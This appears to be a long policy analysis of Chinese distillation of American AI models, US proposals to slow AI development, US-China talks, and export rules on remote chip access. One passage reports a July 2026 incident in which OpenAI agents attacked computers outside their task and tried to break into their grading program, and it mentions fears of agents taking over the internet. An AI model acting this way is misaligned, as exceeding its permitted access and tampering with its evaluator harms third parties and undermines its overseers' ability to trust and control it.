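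Commercial rivals have accused each other too. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry. The dispute didn't establish that OpenAI had trained on Claude's answers. But OpenAI's defence resembles Beijing's, and it shows how readily a developer treats its own use of a rival's model as normal.

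These cases involve two possible wrongs, breach of contract and fraud. A customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a competing model on the answers breaks a contract, while someone who uses a stolen card or a false identity commits fraud, whatever they use the model for. The Alpaca team used an ordinary account. The Chinese companies, if Anthropic is right, used fraudulent ones on a far larger scale than in any known American case. American critics often call both wrongs "theft", which makes a breach of terms sound worse than it is and lets Beijing respond to an accusation of fraud by defending distillation.

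A third possible wrong concerns the people whose data crossed the border. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek probably breached privacy law and their own terms by forwarding customers' requests to Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that the forwarded material included data from a Chinese police case-management system. China restricts the transfer of sensitive data abroad, so Beijing has a reason to stop this practice even if it rejects American complaints about distillation.

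## July to November 2026: proposals to slow AI development and talks between Washington and Beijing

On 28 July 2026, days after the US Treasury secretary threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, more than a thousand employees of American AI companies asked Washington for a way to slow AI development. Over the next two months, the heads of several of those companies endorsed a slower pace, six companies signed an accord with the White House, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Nothing comparable had followed the release of R1 in 2025. Complaints about copying peaked in the same months, so copying may have contributed to these developments.

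### A letter asking for the means to slow down

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, and Willison also names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

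*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the letter's signatories want the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one ever becomes necessary. The letter does not commit anyone to slowing down. According to its opening lines, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and it is hard to predict how much faster AI would then advance. Reece (2026) quotes another sentence, which lists developing "security measures" as one use for the time gained. These might include protection against copying, but the phrase is too general to tell.

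Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off slowing down together but any company that slowed alone would lose out. The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman said that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The reason he gave was that models were becoming more capable.

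### Amodei's plan and its supporters

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have, but he is not asking them to halt training. In 2023 he saw little sense in such proposals, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

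Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an attack in July on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. A large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

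Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators access much like an employee's so they can check its safety practices. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, reports that Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He also proposes a "speed limit" on AI's improvement of itself, modelled on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside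 as one answering users' questions.

Only the first step has begun. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic committed to it at once and had started working with evaluators by November. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but outlined no policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

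The New Indian Express points out that none of these endorsements named a rate of progress, so they did not require their authors to give anything up. The article adds that bank examiners work for the regulator, while these evaluators would work under contract to the companies they evaluate. Even if the evaluators do their job well, the promises do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In his November essay, Amodei therefore proposed legislation that would include limits on the speed of development, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

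### How closed leaks would buy time

Amodei's views on China connect slowing down with copying. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects could pull ahead, and Amodei believes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". According to The New Indian Express, he also wants chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security. The article describes an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

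The two demands are compatible if American companies use their lead to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American companies so closely. By Amodei's rule, American companies could give up about half a year of progress with the present lead, and a little over a year if they stopped every leak. Only the longer lead would allow the year or two he hopes for. Stopping distillation alone would add less to the lead, because Chinese developers also learn from published research, stolen secrets and methods that American companies have already tested.

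Amodei wants companies to slow down now, even if leaks haven't been closed. He writes that they need not take the steps strictly in order, and he committed Anthropic to evaluators without waiting for Washington to act against distillers. In November he summarised the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In his plan, secrecy and coordination among American companies are complements, because closing leaks lets the companies slow down for longer. The invented example of a six-month pause worked the same way, since only a leader with the longer lead could pause alone and stay ahead.

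Anthropic also had reasons to want a crackdown on distillation even if nobody planned to slow down. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, it argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules for it, and that their main task was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

ChinaTalk also gives a reason to doubt Amodei's rule. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. When the leader slows down, they lose some of that help and may slow down too. Suppose following the Americans gives Chinese developers six months of progress. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. On this view, leakage makes it safer for the leader to slow down alone, so the United States could regulate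 its own companies without an agreement with China. But part of the effect in this example comes from secrecy, because outsiders can't distil an unreleased model. Delaying releases also doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

Measures against leaks are harder to reconcile with Amodei's third step, an agreement with China. The New Indian Express cites a theoretical model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk. In the model's closest case to Amodei's fears, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and restricting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. This is a serious objection to relying on export controls to bring about an agreement, though not to using them to gain time.

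Beijing may also see the measures as hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act while it still can. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or the American AI effort before such a lead became permanent.

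### What governments agreed in September

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they planned to hold the dialogue in November and discuss AI's risks and benefits. Neither country agreed to slow AI development or to let the other inspect its companies.

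Trump ruled out a slowdown the same weekend, saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." According to the argument for coordination, a leader seeks an agreement when it can't keep its lead, but Trump refused to slow down because he thought the United States could keep its lead. He had already answered Amodei's essay with "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

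On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains. Amodei thought some of its steps were similar to his embedded evaluators. An auditor could make a later agreement on pace easier to verify, but the accord's reported terms cover how companies supervise their work and do not address its pace.

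### Rogue agents, automated research and copying

| Step (2026) | Participants | What they agreed | What binds them | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, 28 July | Employees of American companies | To ask Washington for tools to pace AI | Nothing | AI may soon automate AI research |
| Essay and replies, from 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI, with general support from Musk and Hassabis | To admit outside evaluators | Public promises | Faster progress through AI research by AI; the Hugging Face attack |
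| AI dialogue, 25 September | The US and Chinese governments | An incident channel and talks in November | Political commitments | To handle incidents and discuss risks and benefits |
| Accord, 29 September | Trump and six American companies | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Nothing enforceable | To have companies police themselves |

The dates alone can't show whether copying helped cause these steps. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, so when the employees published their letter 12 days later, they had recent news of both uncontrolled agents and a Chinese model close to the frontier.

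Their stated reasons suggest that copying wasn't why they wanted to slow down. The letter opens with automated research, and neither of the two developments that persuaded Amodei involves a rival. Altman's two main worries, according to Kumari, were that people would lose control of AI and that one person or company would gain too much power. Public statements can leave out embarrassing motives, but Anthropic complained openly about copying and wanted the government to stop it, even though it was preparing to sell shares and had good reason not to tell investors that it couldn't protect its lead. Willison notes that it called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" shortly before the letter appeared, and it published its count of 190 million exchanges two days before Amodei's essay.

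The Hugging Face attack probably explains what happened in September better than it explains the July letter. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun, a writer, wrongly remembers the letter as coming before the attack, but she also recalls that the attack still wasn't a major public issue in mid-August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation on 26 August, and Amodei relied on it two weeks later. Sun adds that public anger about data centres merged with the new fear of uncontrolled agents, neither of which has anything to do with distillation. Automated research is the more likely cause of the July letter, since the letter begins with it.

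The companies' dilemma would exist even without Chinese copying. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch them. If either slowed down alone, the other would benefit first, and nobody has shown that either keeps up by copying the other. David Sacks objects that the two companies need no permission to slow down, according to The New Indian Express. That is true if each acts alone, but a joint limit on progress could break competition law.

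Alberto suggests that American companies can consider slowing down because China is too far behind to take over, which is almost the reverse of the coordination argument. Copying probably did little to start these proposals, but it had more influence on their terms, because Amodei's limit on how far to slow down depends on how quickly Chinese developers can follow.

### The talks in Chengdu and Shenzhen

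American officials raised copying directly with China in July, at meetings in Chengdu. Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting where it amounted to such theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Reuters relied on a single US official for its account of the Chinese response, and China's internet regulator did not respond to the agency's questions.

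The same official said that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The argument for coordination starts from the same belief, that copying was shortening the American lead. In the reported exchange, however, Washington spoke of copying as theft, and no one linked it to the pace of development.

The Chinese offer was narrower than it sounds. If LawAI is right that distillation would very probably not count as trade secret theft even in an American court, Beijing could accept the principle without ever having to act on it. A promise to prosecute people who use false identities and stolen cards would have helped the American companies more, and Beijing could have made it without condemning distillation. Eight Chinese agencies had encouraged distillation in January as a way to bring cheaper AI into factories, though their policy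 doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

China may have its own reasons to restrict the practice. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. ChinaTalk also discusses military secrets that leaked into Claude through resellers, and the growing attention of China's Ministry of State Security. Both governments could so gain from shutting down the resellers, but American agencies were still publicly accusing Chinese companies in September, two months after Chengdu.

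Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His concern is close to the worry Amodei and Altman had expressed about uncontrolled agents, and it gives the two governments a shared reason to talk, regardless of who copied whose models.

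The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The newspaper does not list distillation among the pledges. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump's opening remarks and the Chinese account did not mention chips either, and that the White House had not yet published its own account. It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place as planned.

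George Chen, a consultant, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the results were modest because farm trade is easier to advance than AI or export controls, and the two sides may want to build trust with something easy. Trust was low that week. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and China's commerce ministry was threatening to retaliate.

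## November and December 2026: limits on overseas computing and delayed Chinese models

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an American rule took effect that restricts how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu (Z.AI) was late with its next flagship model and that Moonshot might have to wait longer between major releases. The newspaper's anonymous sources attributed this to the new rule and to American companies' stronger defences against distillation.

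### Renting chips instead of buying them

The United States already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023 the requirement has also covered companies outside China that have a Chinese parent, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But a Chinese developer could still rent capacity in a data centre outside China, for example in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The data centre owned the chips, so no chips were exported to a Chinese company.

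The new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", restricts computing power for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power "to or for" such companies.

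The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, a figure The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

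DeepSeek used H800s, which are about as fast as H100s at these calculations. Based on its published figures, pretraining V3 on 750 of these chips would have taken about five months, and turning it into R1 would have taken only eight days. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still do a good deal of post-training, but pretraining a much larger model than V3 would be impractically slow.

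Splitting the work among several sites may not avoid the limit. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer might rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and run a different experiment at each, but if it connected the sites to train one model, they would probably count as linked.

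Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage that also extends the rule to a data centre whose customer isn't Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company. Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't tell them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese customer. These checks resemble Anthropic's attempts to find out who is behind a reseller's account, but a cluster of 750 chips is harder to hide than an API customer.

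Computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products to shoppers, needs no licence but does require a report to BIS. This exception may help Chinese shopping and social media companies. These companies also develop AI models, but they can't use the exempt computing to do so.

### Licences and the February deadline

A data centre must also get a licence before it starts using chips it already has to provide restricted access, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS guidance issued on 1 December set the deadline for some of these operators at 17 February 2027, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

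BIS will review applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but notes that the rule doesn't explain how BIS will decide. The rule also doesn't specify what happens to a data centre that applies in time but doesn't get a licence within the 90 days.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that American export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now claims that even the older rules covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's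 computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

### Chip access as the stated reason

The only reason BIS (2026) gives for the rule in its announcement is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The announcement doesn't mention distillation. The rule's statement of purpose, as quoted by Holland & Knight, is also about foreign actors using American computing power to threaten national security.

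The rule even removes a measure against leakage by formally deleting the export controls on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington had already abandoned. The deletion changes little in practice, but it fits the rule's stated focus on chips.

Kratsios had already connected chip access with distillation in his July accusations against Moonshot. Concern about copying may therefore have made the rule more attractive to American officials, but BIS's announcement provides no evidence that it did.

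### Effects in Southeast Asia and Beijing's reaction

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

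Nvidia halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a headline published alongside The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times reports that data-centre operators in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300, one of the company's newer chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Weaker Chinese demand or a growing supply of chips might explain the fall.

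Malaysia had begun to tighten its own supervision of data centres before the rule came out. Its trade minister had said they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia also planned to alert them to companies on American blacklists. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Arrangements like this are hard to detect if a supplier checks only its direct customer's identity.

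China's commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate, but no licence decisions were public yet, so Beijing could still hope that BIS would let some existing arrangements continue.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Two people familiar with the matter told reporters that the model was behind schedule, and one said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The Business Times published the report on 26 November, and VOA attributes it to Reuters. Zhipu didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

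The same person said that Zhipu had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the model was about a month late before the rule had any effect, and the safeguards caused only part of that delay. The rule could delay the release by up to three more months, or longer if it slipped beyond March.

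The rule can hardly explain why Zhipu missed its November date, because it took effect late in the month and existing providers had until February to obtain a licence. Zhipu may have had ordinary technical problems with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind its latest release. Companies without such restrictions miss release dates too, as OpenAI did twice with gpt-oss. A source close to Zhipu might also prefer to blame American policy for the delay.

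The delay to Moonshot's models is only a forecast. A person familiar with the company's operations said the usual six months between major releases could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. BIS hasn't imposed a complete ban, and Moonshot could still use overseas data centres that obtain a licence or stay below the limit.

Suppose that each new Moonshot model matches what the best American model could do six months earlier. With six months between releases, Moonshot is 12 months behind just before its next release, and nine months behind on average. With a year between releases, those figures rise to 18 and 12 months. Doubling the interval would add three months to its average lag. A shortage of computing power could also make the models weaker, which would add to the lag.

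The News International makes two further claims but names no source for either. It reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre. At $7.19 an hour each, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year. A B300 is much faster than an H100, so the deal would probably have exceeded the limit. The newspaper also reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. If the second claim is accurate, it is more informative than Zhipu's missed date because it separates the effect of distillation from that of computing.

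### Post-training now, pretraining later

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that anti-distillation measures would probably have an effect sooner. They interfere with post-training, which developers repeat for smaller updates between flagship models. A company that can't collect new answers from Claude or GPT can instead write its own examples, train on answers from an open-weight model, or rely more on reinforcement learning with problems that a program can check. It can also reuse old answers, although these become less useful as American models improve.

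Chan expects limits on remote computing to matter more for pretraining the next flagship models. A pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a company can't easily replace a large overseas cluster with several small ones. The effect takes longer to appear because a model released this winter may have finished pretraining before the rule took effect. Models scheduled for pretraining after February are more likely to be affected.

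Zhipu's release of GLM-5.4 on 23 November is evidence against the strongest claims about distillation, because it shows that the safeguards didn't stop Zhipu from improving its models. Zhipu built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, so this was the kind of intermediate release that Chan expected the safeguards to slow down. Zhipu claims that a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Outsiders don't know whether the release was late or whether the model would have been better with more answers from American models.

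Moonshot has denied to Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. If the denial is true, better safeguards should hardly affect its next model, but losing access to overseas chips could still delay it. The forecast about Moonshot's release interval mentions only computing, so it is consistent with the denial.

### The move to Huawei chips

Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. That should make Zhipu less vulnerable to the rule than Moonshot, though an anonymous Zhipu source still expects it to delay GLM-5.5.

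Huawei's chips aren't yet an adequate replacement. According to Triolo, China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training, and nobody knows whether Huawei's systems can run reliably for long enough. Pretraining requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and each failure can interrupt the run. Developers also have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain such runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

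Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the move to domestic chips could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. As long as Chinese developers can rent Nvidia chips, they have little commercial reason to accept slower hardware and rewrite their software. If they lose that access, they have to do both. Huawei then gains customers who find faults in its systems and pay for improvements, and developers who have already adapted have a head start. An American threat to cut off computing power would then be less effective.

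Lutnick and Sacks had the same concern when they defended H20 sales in 2025. The new rule pushes Chinese developers towards Huawei, but Beijing was already moving in that direction when it discouraged purchases of the H20. The rule may therefore speed up a change that China would have made anyway, in which case it reduces American influence by less.

The number of chips Huawei can make matters as much as their quality. If it can't make enough, Chinese developers could spend years adapting to its systems and still lack the computing power for the largest models. The American lead would then last longer than Chan's forecast suggests. If Huawei quickly solves its problems with both quality and production, the United States will have gained a short delay and lost some of its leverage. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough in AI within two years might still accept that trade, but someone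 who expects a long competition has more reason to worry about the lost leverage.

Chan's proposed test is how well Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Until such models come close to the frontier, overseas computing remains valuable to Chinese developers, and Washington can offer licences in return for concessions such as action against resellers that use stolen cards. Those licences will be worth less to Beijing as Huawei's systems improve.

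## How much of the catch-up came from copying

The American measures against distillation rest on a belief that Chinese developers would be much further behind without it. The late release of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is only weak evidence for this belief, because the delay could have had other causes. People who have looked at the question disagree widely about how much distillation helped, and few give a number.

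### From "the core" to "oversold"

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI development. Anthropic had been more careful in February, writing that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In September Anthropic said its own research had found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It published no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the uplift amounts to a month of progress or a year.

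Moonshot credits Kimi K3's progress to its architecture and training recipes. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, doubts the strongest American claims. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she says public information doesn't show how much distillation helps Chinese developers, but distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they keep up. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, beren (2026) goes further and calls the effect "oversold". The writer works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has an interest in defending the practice.

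Some of this disagreement comes from confusing how much a company uses answers from American models with how much worse its own models would be without them. American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to hire experts in mathematics, medicine or finance, who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire Chinese experts to do the same, and beren thinks they prefer to query models because it is vastly cheaper. If so, a company could rely heavily on distillation and still be able to replace it by spending more. The agencies' evidence is about companies' use of distillation, but the case for sanctions depends on what would happen without it.

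### What students acquire from a teacher's text

Early experiments suggested that a model trained on another model's answers learns little except their style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

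But the students did no better than before on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse, no matter how much of this text they trained on. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had missed the errors. Copying one narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the students came close to ChatGPT on questions of that kind. Using a larger base model helped more than adding answers, and Gudibande and colleagues advised open developers to work on base models instead.

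Their student models were small, and chat answers lack the long reasoning traces that distillers now seek. *s1*, a January 2025 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, showed how much such traces can help. The researchers chose 1,000 questions, collected traces from Google's Gemini and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so Alibaba's own training had probably supplied the knowledge, and the traces taught the model to reason with it at length.

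*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a similar test with newer teachers and a much smaller student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The scores are the percentage of problems solved.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
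| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

Traces helped a great deal on the easy problems, but on the hard ones they added only one to five percentage points to what the student had gained from final answers. The untrained student scored so low that it was probably failing partly because it didn't format its answers as expected, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format. Summaries of the teacher's reasoning also helped, though less than full traces, which matters because American companies now show their customers summaries.

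Distilled models learn more than their teacher's style. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced the steps that distilled models took on new test problems and found that some came from the teacher. Those steps tended to appear in correct solutions. This is a correlation, but it would be hard to explain if the models had learned only style.

A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can struggle with traces from stronger reasoners. It measures how well a trace suits a student by giving the student part of a correct trace and counting how often it can finish the problem. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that developers of open training sets have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher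 is often a smaller, unexpected one. The mismatch probably matters less for a student as large as Kimi K3.

Anthropic also claims that gains in reasoning spread to other subjects. It reports that in its research, a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues found almost no such spread, though they used weaker student models and no reasoning traces. The mathematics experiments don't test Anthropic's claim, and the company hasn't published the results that would test it.

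### The exchanges as training data

Anthropic's counts look very large compared with the data used to fine-tune R1, but small compared with the data used to pretrain V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates at about 4 billion tokens, assuming roughly 5,000 tokens per sample. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many.

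Comparing exchanges with these figures requires assuming a length for each exchange. Lambert uses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, adopts the lower figure. Much of that length may be repetition, because a coding program typically sends the whole conversation again with every request. Suppose a task takes 50 requests and each adds 1,000 new tokens. The exchanges grow from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and average 25,500, but only 1,000 tokens in each are new. The table therefore uses both 10,000 and 1,000 tokens per exchange.

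| Exchanges Anthropic reported | Multiple of R1's 800,000 samples | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Share of V3's pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (DeepSeek, February) | 0.19 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.001–0.01% |
| 16 million (three companies, February) | 20 | 16 billion | 160 billion | 0.1–1.1% |
| 151 million (Alibaba, September) | 189 | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1–10% |

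The US intelligence agencies' estimate fits below the top of this range. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports their estimate that Chinese companies have extracted "billions" of tokens since 2024. At 10,000 tokens each, the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would total 1.9 trillion tokens. If the agencies were counting the same traffic and meant less than a trillion, the average exchange yielded fewer than about 5,300 tokens.

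These amounts are large for post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a tenfold increase would be reasonable. He concludes that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to meaningfully improve their models' post-training. Even on the lower assumption, Alibaba's exchanges contain 38 times as much text as R1's fine-tuning set.

Copied text could make up only a small share of pretraining data. The February exchanges would supply at most about 1% of V3's pretraining text, and Alibaba's would supply a tenth only if none of the text was repeated. Pretraining also gives a model its breadth of facts and languages, while the distillers mostly sought coding and reasoning. The share can slightly understate the copied text's value, because developers often save their best text for a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called midtraining, where beren finds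 text from frontier models especially useful. But it can't replace the trillions of ordinary tokens that come before.

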